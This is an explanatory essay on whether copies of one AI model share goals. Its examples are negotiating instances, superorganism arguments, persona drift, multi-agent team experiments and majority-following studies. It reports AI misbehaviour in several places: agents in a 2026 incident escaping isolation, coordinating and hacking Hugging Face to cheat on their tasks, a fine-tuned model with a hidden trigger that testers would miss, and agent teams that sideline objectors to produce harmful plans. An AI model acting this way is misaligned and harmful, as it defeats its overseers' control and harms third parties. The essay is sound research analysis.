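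During training, the developer adjusts the weights, first so the model predicts existing text better and later so it gives answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Each running copy is an instance. Its context is everything it has to work with, including its instructions, the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions, and what it observes through tools such as web search. Its behaviour can be written as

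π(action | context; weights),

which means the probability of each action, given that context and those weights. The symbol π stands for the model's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Copying the weights copies the whole policy, which covers what the model would probably do in every possible context. It does not give two instances the same context.

Even instances with the same context can act differently by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of granting a customer a refund and a 30% chance of refusing it. Two instances that receive the same request will decide differently 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each decision then becomes part of that instance's context, so one random difference can lead to others. An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the model to always output the most probable token, though small rounding differences between computers can still change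 an answer.

### A buyer and a seller

Suppose Nadia wants to buy Tom's van. She would pay up to £9,000, and he would accept anything from £7,000. Each asks an instance of the same model to negotiate. Nadia's instance has instructions to get the lowest price it can, and Tom's has instructions to get the highest. If the price under discussion is £7,300, the model's policy might be:

π(agree | Nadia's instructions; weights) = 0.9

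π(agree | Tom's instructions; weights) = 0.1

The instances oppose each other although their weights are identical. If Nadia and Tom swapped instructions, the instances would swap behaviour. Two human negotiators who swapped sides might not swap behaviour, because one could be tougher than the other on either side.

Whether the instances share a goal depends on what each is trying to bring about.

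| Outcome | Nadia gains | Tom gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at £7,300 | £1,700 | £300 | £2,000 |
| Sale at £8,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Sale at £8,700 | £300 | £1,700 | £2,000 |
| No sale | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If each instance aims to get the most for its own client, one prefers a higher price and the other a lower one. If both aim for the largest total gain, any of these prices will do, and they could tell each other their clients' limits and settle at once. Nadia might well object, since she wanted someone on her side.

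### "The task gets done" and "I get my task done"

The negotiators' first possible goal is agent-relative, because "my client" means Nadia for one instance and Tom for the other. The same problem can arise between instances working for the same organization.

Suppose a hospital runs two instances of a model and has one hour of computer time left before midnight. One instance has to check tomorrow's drug orders and the other has to sort old invoices. Each job takes an hour. If both instances have the goal of getting the hospital's most important task done, the second will give up the computer once it knows about the drug orders. If each has the goal "I get my task done", they will compete for the computer. Telling the second instance more about the drug orders won't settle the dispute, because it may already know that they matter more.

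A developer couldn't tell which goal the model has by watching each instance work alone, because the instance would finish its task in either case. The developer would have to create a conflict like this one and see what happened. The result may depend on training. A model trained in teams and scored on the team's result might learn to give way, while one scored only on its own assignment might not.

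### Copying compared with human formation

Copying differs from formation in more than accuracy.

| | Human formation | Copying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Each member learns a somewhat different version | Every weight is the same |
| Cost | Teachers and novices must spend time on each new member | The first training is expensive, but each extra copy needs only storage and computing power |
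| Speed | At least about four years from novitiate to final vows | The time it takes to transfer and load a file |
| Drift | Errors can add up from one generation to the next | The weights do not drift, but behaviour can change as an instance's context grows |
| Reversal | Nobody can return a monk to his first day | An operator can clear the context or reload an earlier version |
| Shared errors | Members make partly different mistakes | Every copy has the same flaws |

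*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes fast, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, provided the hardware is available. An operator who deletes a digital mind could immediately replace it with a fully capable copy of the latest version. Human reproduction takes nine months, and the baby must then learn from scratch.

Copies of a model are less useful for checking one another's work because they share errors. Suppose three people each miss a dangerous clause in 5% of contracts, and their mistakes are independent. At least two of them will miss it in only about 0.7% of contracts. If a flaw in a model's weights makes it miss the clause in a particular 5% of contracts, all three copies will miss it in the same 5%. Using several copies still helps with mistakes caused by random sampling.

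Copying reproduces whatever training produced, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose a developer wants honest answers, but the people rating the model's answers prefer flattery. If the model learns to flatter, ten thousand copies of it will agree closely with one another, but they will all flatter instead of giving the honest answers the developer wanted.

A developer can also change a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. This changes the weights, so the new version is not an exact copy, even if the company sells it under the same name. The difference in behavior can be much larger than one would expect from the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code.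 The fine-tuned version gave answers the researchers judged misaligned, such as praise for harming or controlling people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers mainly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have approved that version, and every copy would have had the same hidden behaviour.

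### Superorganisms and copy clans

Long before today's language models existed, some researchers expected copied minds to cooperate far better than people do. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He argued that groups of related copies could form "superorganisms", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent programs in general.

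His argument starts with a saved emulation whose motives its owner trusts. Copies begin with the same motives, so the owner can learn about all of them by thoroughly testing some in staged situations. Their values could then diverge as they had different experiences. To prevent this, each copy would agree to be deleted after working for a short time, and a fresh copy of the saved version would replace it.

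These groups would also be more productive. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, then start a copy from that point for each short job. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold. In a competitive market, emulations that refused deletion would earn too little to pay for their computing power, and superorganisms would come to dominate.

Shulman recognized that even identical copies of a self-concerned person would rather escape than accept deletion, because each would have the agent-relative goal "I survive". To show how members of a superorganism would differ, he described a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's side. Self-concerned individuals would see a 90% chance of death, while members of a superorganism would see a loss that new copies could soon replace.

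Bostrom made a similar argument in *Forms of Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought it almost impossible to get a large group of people to pursue exactly the same purpose. A "copy clan", a group of copies of a program, would avoid this problem, and its members could also exchange memories. A billion copies could update one another periodically, so that each knew what any of them had learned in the previous hour.

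Bostrom defines a copy clan as a group of identical or nearly identical programs "sharing a common goal". This definition already includes the agreement that copying is supposed to explain, so copies that each want to finish their own task would not count as a copy clan. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, goes further and treats well-aligned goals as a result of duplication, but this is true only if the original's goals don't refer to the original itself.

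The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought that agents with perfectly matched values could still coordinate poorly, and that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for itself. One reader added that copies who all put the individual first would share a value but gain little of a superorganism's advantage.

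Hanson also objected that frequent deletion would slow innovation. If copies adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to combine what they learn into one mind, and a generalist copy may do each job worse than a specialist. Shulman's method therefore prevents drift partly by preventing copies from learning. Hanson conceded that copies of the same highly trained worker would find it easier to agree on values, but he saw no reason to expect much more large-scale coordination as a result.

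Operators already use language models in a way that resembles Shulman's scheme. They typically end an instance when its task is finished and start the next one from the same weights. But many instances now keep notes for later instances. These notes preserve useful experience and may also preserve whatever went wrong.

### Whether an instance is an individual

These arguments treat each copy as an individual with its own goals. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that the human idea of an individual fits AI systems. He compares them to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is in some sense an individual, since someone can cut it down without felling the others, but the whole grove is also an individual in some sense.

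A person's body, mind and motives normally go together, so we don't need to specify which one we mean. With an AI model, "it" could mean the weights, a single conversation, or the character the model presents in many conversations. The van sale has two negotiators if we count instances, but only one if we count sets of weights. The aim of paying less belongs to Nadia's instance, while a general readiness to help the user may belong to the character that both instances present.

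Kulveit thinks assumptions based on humans can mislead people about AI models in two opposite ways. People may expect a model to keep the same motives from one conversation to the next, as humans usually do, when it may not. They may also overlook cooperation between instances that never communicate but have learned the same habits and expect the same things of each other. He suggests trying to fence with a toothpick in each hand, which is hard to turn into a real fight because the same brain controls both hands.

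The toothpicks are only an analogy, since one brain moves both hands at once and two instances run separately. But the point about stability is a serious problem for applying Shulman's argument to language models. He imagined copying an adult with settled loyalties. If a model's apparent goals depend mostly on its context, its copies will have exactly the same dependence and may still aim at different things in different contexts.

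It's also difficult to find out which description is right by asking a model, because its answers tend to match what the conversation implies about it. A researcher may therefore find a consistent individual, or the opposite, depending on which they expect.

### How stable a model is across questions and roles

Experiments on how stable a model's values are have had mixed results. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of more capable models fitted a single consistent ranking more closely. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed when the researchers presented the questions differently. A model could therefore look consistent in one format and give different answers in another.

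A model can play the same role very consistently across separate runs. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play particular patients and complete a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms, with 50 runs for each role. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 2–4% of the mean for five of the models and 7.7% for the sixth, GPT OSS. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score.

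Those figures are the standard deviation divided by the average, a calculation Harrison and Klein criticized, but the calculation does not easily explain identical answers in 50 runs. When the researchers instead asked four of the models to play a healthy person, the scores fell close to the minimum. With no role, different models' scores covered nearly the whole scale. The instructions therefore had a large effect on what instances reported about themselves, and the choice of weights mattered most when the instructions left the role open.

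This is evidence that copies with the same instructions behave alike, but not that they have the same goals, because a model can consistently play a patient without having any of the patient's concerns.

### What happens in long conversations

*Stable Personas* (2026) compared how five models described themselves with how an observer rated them as a conversation went on. The figures below are for the default persona, usually from 20 conversations per model.

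| Model | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Standard deviation of self-reports, turn 18 | Observer's rating, turn 6 | Observer's rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18.4 | 19.4 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek | 10.0 | 8.7 | 4.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini | 12.4 | 15.6 | 4.12 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| GPT 5.1 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 1.64 | 2.68 | 1.65 |
| GPT OSS | 15.7 | 17.2 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1.22 |

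If each model counts equally, the published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between models account for 45% to 57% of the variance in self-reports, depending on the turn. Among the European managers discussed earlier, differences between employers accounted for at most about 4% of the variance on any personality scale. Sharing weights therefore seems to make instances much more alike than sharing an employer makes people. The comparison is rough because these instances also had the same persona, while the managers had led different lives.

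Instances of the same model still differed from one another. By turn 18, DeepSeek's self-reports averaged 8.7, with a standard deviation of 4.57. Self-reports could also change less than behaviour. Claude's self-reports rose by about half a standard deviation between turns 6 and 18, while the observer's ratings of it rose by about one.

The subject of a conversation can affect how far a model moves from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how closely they keep to their normal assistant persona. In its analysis of 15,000 user messages, technical questions and clearly limited tasks kept models close to the persona. Messages that revealed emotional distress, asked a model to reflect on its own workings or had it write in a particular voice tended to move it away. An instance that spends the day fixing code may therefore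 stay closer to its starting character than one that comforts a distressed person.

Copies of a model may drift without becoming less alike. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when the 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. It also discusses the idea that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever form its training reinforced most. If so, separate copies could drift from their instructions and still develop the same character.

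Nor does drift always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in long conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced it. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each turn adds 2 points of drift, while 80% of the earlier drift carries over:

*D*(next) = 0.8*D*(now) + 2.

Drift then levels off at 10 points, where each turn removes as much drift as it adds. If reminders cut the share of drift that carries over from one turn to the next to 60%, the limit falls to 5 points. Reminders work somewhat like the founder's text in the earlier calculation about monks, which also limited how far later members could drift.

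A bad example in a model's context can draw it away from its goal more easily than direct pressure. For *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told AI agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal when pressured to abandon it. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. An operator could avoid this by giving a new instance the original instructions without the old record, but the new instance would then lack anything useful the earlier one had learned.

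## How groups of AI agents built on one model have behaved

Copies of one model can agree because they share weights, because they received the same instructions, or because they communicated. Suppose ten instances all recommend the same hotel for a conference. Training may have made the model favor that hotel, in which case each instance would have picked it alone. The organizers may have told all ten to find the cheapest hotel, in which case instances of a different model would probably pick it too. Or one instance may have posted its choice and the others copied it. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running the instances alone, changing their instructions, or replacing some of them with another model.

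### A team compared with a single agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to a team whose members all ran the same model in different roles. Most of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

In ten of the tasks, a simulated client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized, so a profitable but harmful plan was always available. On the team, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent used for comparison received the list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing. This made role-playing alone less likely to explain any difference between the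 single agent and the team.

In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. A project manager split up the work, and coding agents approved one another's code. One program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, but false stories in the data tended to get more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

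An AI judge gave the proposals one score for business value and another, which the researchers call an ethics score, for how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The software's ethics score depended on how many false articles it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

In a blog post about the experiment, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted to earn more from lending. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 1.0 out of 1 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The team of agents proposed finding customers in poor districts and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

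With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the AI judge's seven-point ethics scale. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also rated the single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams. The AI judge's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, so its scores may overstate the difference.

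The lower scores could occur without any change in the model's goals. A team can put more effort into a proposal than one agent can, and where profit conflicts with ethics, more effort put into profit will tend to lower the ethics score. The researchers gave the single coding agent extra rounds of work, which partly accounts for this difference in effort in the software tasks.

### How the teams lost their objectors

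The team's members had the same weights but saw different parts of the problem. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did their part without considering the harm. Some of the agents with narrow jobs ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent writing the proposal heard mainly from those who were willing to help.

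This is a form of attrition. The remaining agents agreed more, although no agent had changed its view. Suppose each instance of a model has a 60% chance of objecting to a harmful request. If eight instances form a team that removes objectors, and one willing instance is enough to finish the job, the team fails to carry out the request only when all eight object. If their decisions are independent, that happens about 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). The team is therefore much more likely to comply than any single member, even though all eight have the same policy.

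In the real teams, differences in role probably mattered more than chance. Excluding objectors also can't explain the whole ethics gap, because the software teams failed in a different way. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximized false stories and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent, which had written a more balanced algorithm, approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. Single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model without such safeguards in 37 of 50.

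The objectors and the agents that ignored them may have had the same goals. The results for single agents suggest that the web searcher might have objected too if it had been responsible for the whole proposal. The teams shared an instruction to produce a good proposal, and their emails determined whose contributions counted. An objection by one copy did not always persuade another, even though they had the same weights.

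### How much the model and the structure mattered

Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying their roles, chains of command and contact lists. These changes made little difference. Instructions mattered more. The larger the share of agents that had not been told to ignore ethics, the more ethical and less profitable the proposals became.

The model mattered a great deal. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

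| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News articles | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, it made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model therefore helped the team in only some tasks.

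Another Claude model, Sonnet 4, showed gaps between teams and single agents about as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generally showed no such gaps, but its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone. GPT-5-mini's teams worked badly because it had trouble sending emails in the right format. Claude's principles may also be an unfair standard for OpenAI's models. In a second test, based on OpenAI's own published rules, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios. A team of copies can behave worse than one copy, but this experiment gives no reason to think it always will.

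### How copies agree on a meaningless label

In the consultancy, agents could have good reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed those reasons in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* has since published the study as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The details and figures here come from the April 2025 version.

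Each agent in a group starts with one of two arbitrary labels, such as "k" or "z", and half the group has each. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one agent at random.
2. It shows that agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the label each one supports.
3. It asks the agent which label it wants to support, and records the answer.

The agents have no memory and don't see their own previous choices. A run ends when all the agents agree or when each agent has chosen about ten times on average.

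To describe the results, let *m* be the share of the group supporting the first label minus the share supporting the second. The chance that an agent picks the first label is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose the list shows 30 agents for "k" and 20 for "z", so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, the agent picks at random. If *β* is 1, it picks "k" about 60% of the time, and if *β* is 3, about 77% of the time.

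If *β* is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1, a majority can grow, but a few agents may keep straying from it. Even when everyone else supports "k", an agent still picks "z" with a probability of about *e*<sup>−2*β*</sup>. A group of *N* agents will therefore have about *Ne*<sup>−2*β*</sup> strays at any time. This is less than one, and full agreement comes easily, when

*β* > ½ ln *N*.

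If *β* is 2, for example, an agent strays about 1.8% of the time, so a group of 20 usually has no strays, while a group of 500 has about nine. Most models also had a lower *β* in larger groups, which made agreement even harder. The critical size is the *N* at which *β* equals ½ ln *N*. Above that size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially.

| Model | Full agreement among 50 agents, in 20 runs | Approximate critical size |
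|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Never | Not given |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Never | Not given |
| Llama 3 70B | Came close, but not within the time limit | 30 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Always | 1,000 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always | Not tested because of cost |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not given | Above 1,000 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well agree in larger groups. The time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree in a group of 1,000 comes from a single run. De Marzo and colleagues also compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, since maintaining relationships is very different from choosing the same letter as a group of strangers.

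Researchers have offered two conflicting explanations for why larger groups have more trouble, and neither involves the agents' goals. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because models recognize a strong majority in a list of any length but find a weak one harder to detect as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks across models or list lengths. They think the effect depends on the social wording of the request.

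### Why agreeing on a label is not sharing a goal

The agents in these groups agreed because they communicated. The researchers kept swapping the names of the labels to cancel any preference for one letter, so agents who saw no list would have split about evenly. Sharing the same weights gave every agent the same tendency to follow a majority but didn't determine which label would win, so another run could end with everyone on the other label.

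The result would have been different with the words "Yes" and "No", because models strongly preferred "Yes". Separate copies would often have agreed without seeing one another's answers, and an observer who saw only the final vote couldn't tell whether they had agreed this way or by copying the majority.

It made no difference in the experiment which label the agents chose, so their agreement doesn't show whether they shared goals. Drivers competing for the same parking space still keep to the same side of the road. Nadia's and Tom's negotiators could likewise agree to call the van "k" and still argue about its price. To learn about the agents' goals, researchers would have to make one label better for some agents and worse for others, then see which agents gave way.

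A follow-up study by the same team found that groups of well-coordinated agents can agree completely on a wrong decision, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

A group can settle on a choice its members would not make alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how groups of agents converge on one of two words. According to their university, City St George's, single agents running a Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more moved to "gay". Larger groups were more predictable for every model and pair of words, but the size at which the outcome became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

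This is a problem for Shulman's idea that an owner could test some copies to learn how all of them would behave. The tests would have to include groups, and a test with five Llama agents would have missed the reversal.

### The Hugging Face incident

These experiments used small, artificial tasks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

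Many of the 1,200 agents were not running during the attack, so these figures do not mean that 500 refused. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, over 90% joined. METR describes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. Others had reservations but continued, and one reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

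The 1,200 agents were also unusual. OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had usually received a task that was accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. Their high rate of participation therefore can't be generalized to every copy of the model.

About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. METR identifies agents by model, which leaves open whether every instance of the research model had exactly the same weights. The research model's instances didn't have the same information. They had different tasks, starting times and budgets, and although they shared many discoveries on the board, each read different messages at different times.

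It is impossible to tell whether the agent that declined had different goals from the rest, because different information or chance could also explain its choice.

The agreement among the agents that joined is just as hard to interpret. METR used AI agents to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not check the results in detail. Of the 100, 97 seemed to want access to the program that would score their work or information about it, and 89 seemed to want solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping others or strengthening the group. Each agent could have been pursuing the agent-relative goal of passing its own task, since a method of cheating that worked for everyone would also work for that agent.

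Some of the agents' conduct suggests more than self-interest. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR did not notice any trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Several ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances so that others could learn from the results. But many of these volunteers were giving up little, because they had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances. Other agents also pressed them to go ahead. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment to protect its own score, although the result might have helped the group.

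An OpenAI researcher explained some of this behaviour more simply, saying the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might then follow a request on the board as it would an instruction, without sharing any goal with the agent that sent it. But agents sometimes interfered with one another's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name.

### What a test with mixed groups would show

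GPT-5.6 Sol took part, which shows that agents didn't need identical weights to cooperate. But both models came from OpenAI, so they may have learned similar habits in training. Sol produced 122 (about 10%) of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board, but it made up only about 5% of the attackers. It may have been less willing to join, or fewer of its instances may have been running at the right time. The 5% is uncertain because Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes it as a share of the activity rather than of the agents.

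A controlled comparison would be more informative. Shen and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues changed the model from one group to the next, but they did not mix models within a group. Researchers could return to the hospital with one hour of computer time and two waiting tasks. They would pair instances of two models, A and B, decide at random which instance has the urgent task, and record how often the other gives up the computer. In half the trials, they would tell each instance which model its partner runs. These results are made up:

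| Pair | Gives way, partner's model hidden | Gives way, partner's model shown |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 80% | 90% |
| B with B | 40% | 50% |
| A with B | 60% | 45% |

When agents are not told which model their partner runs on, copies of A cooperate more than mixed pairs and copies of B cooperate less, with the mixed pairs exactly halfway between. Model A cooperates more often whoever its partner is, so these results are not evidence that sharing weights increases cooperation. When agents are told, same-model pairs average 70% cooperation and mixed pairs 45%, which would be evidence that agents favour copies of themselves.

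The researchers would also need to repeat the trials with no messages between the instances. If copies still gave way to each other more often than mixed pairs did, communication couldn't be the reason. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a statistical test that could help in longer tasks. It checks whether a group has any structure beyond that of its separate members. It is partly meant to rule out cases where the agents' behaviour merely rises and falls together, as it might if two copies followed the same timetable without responding to each other.
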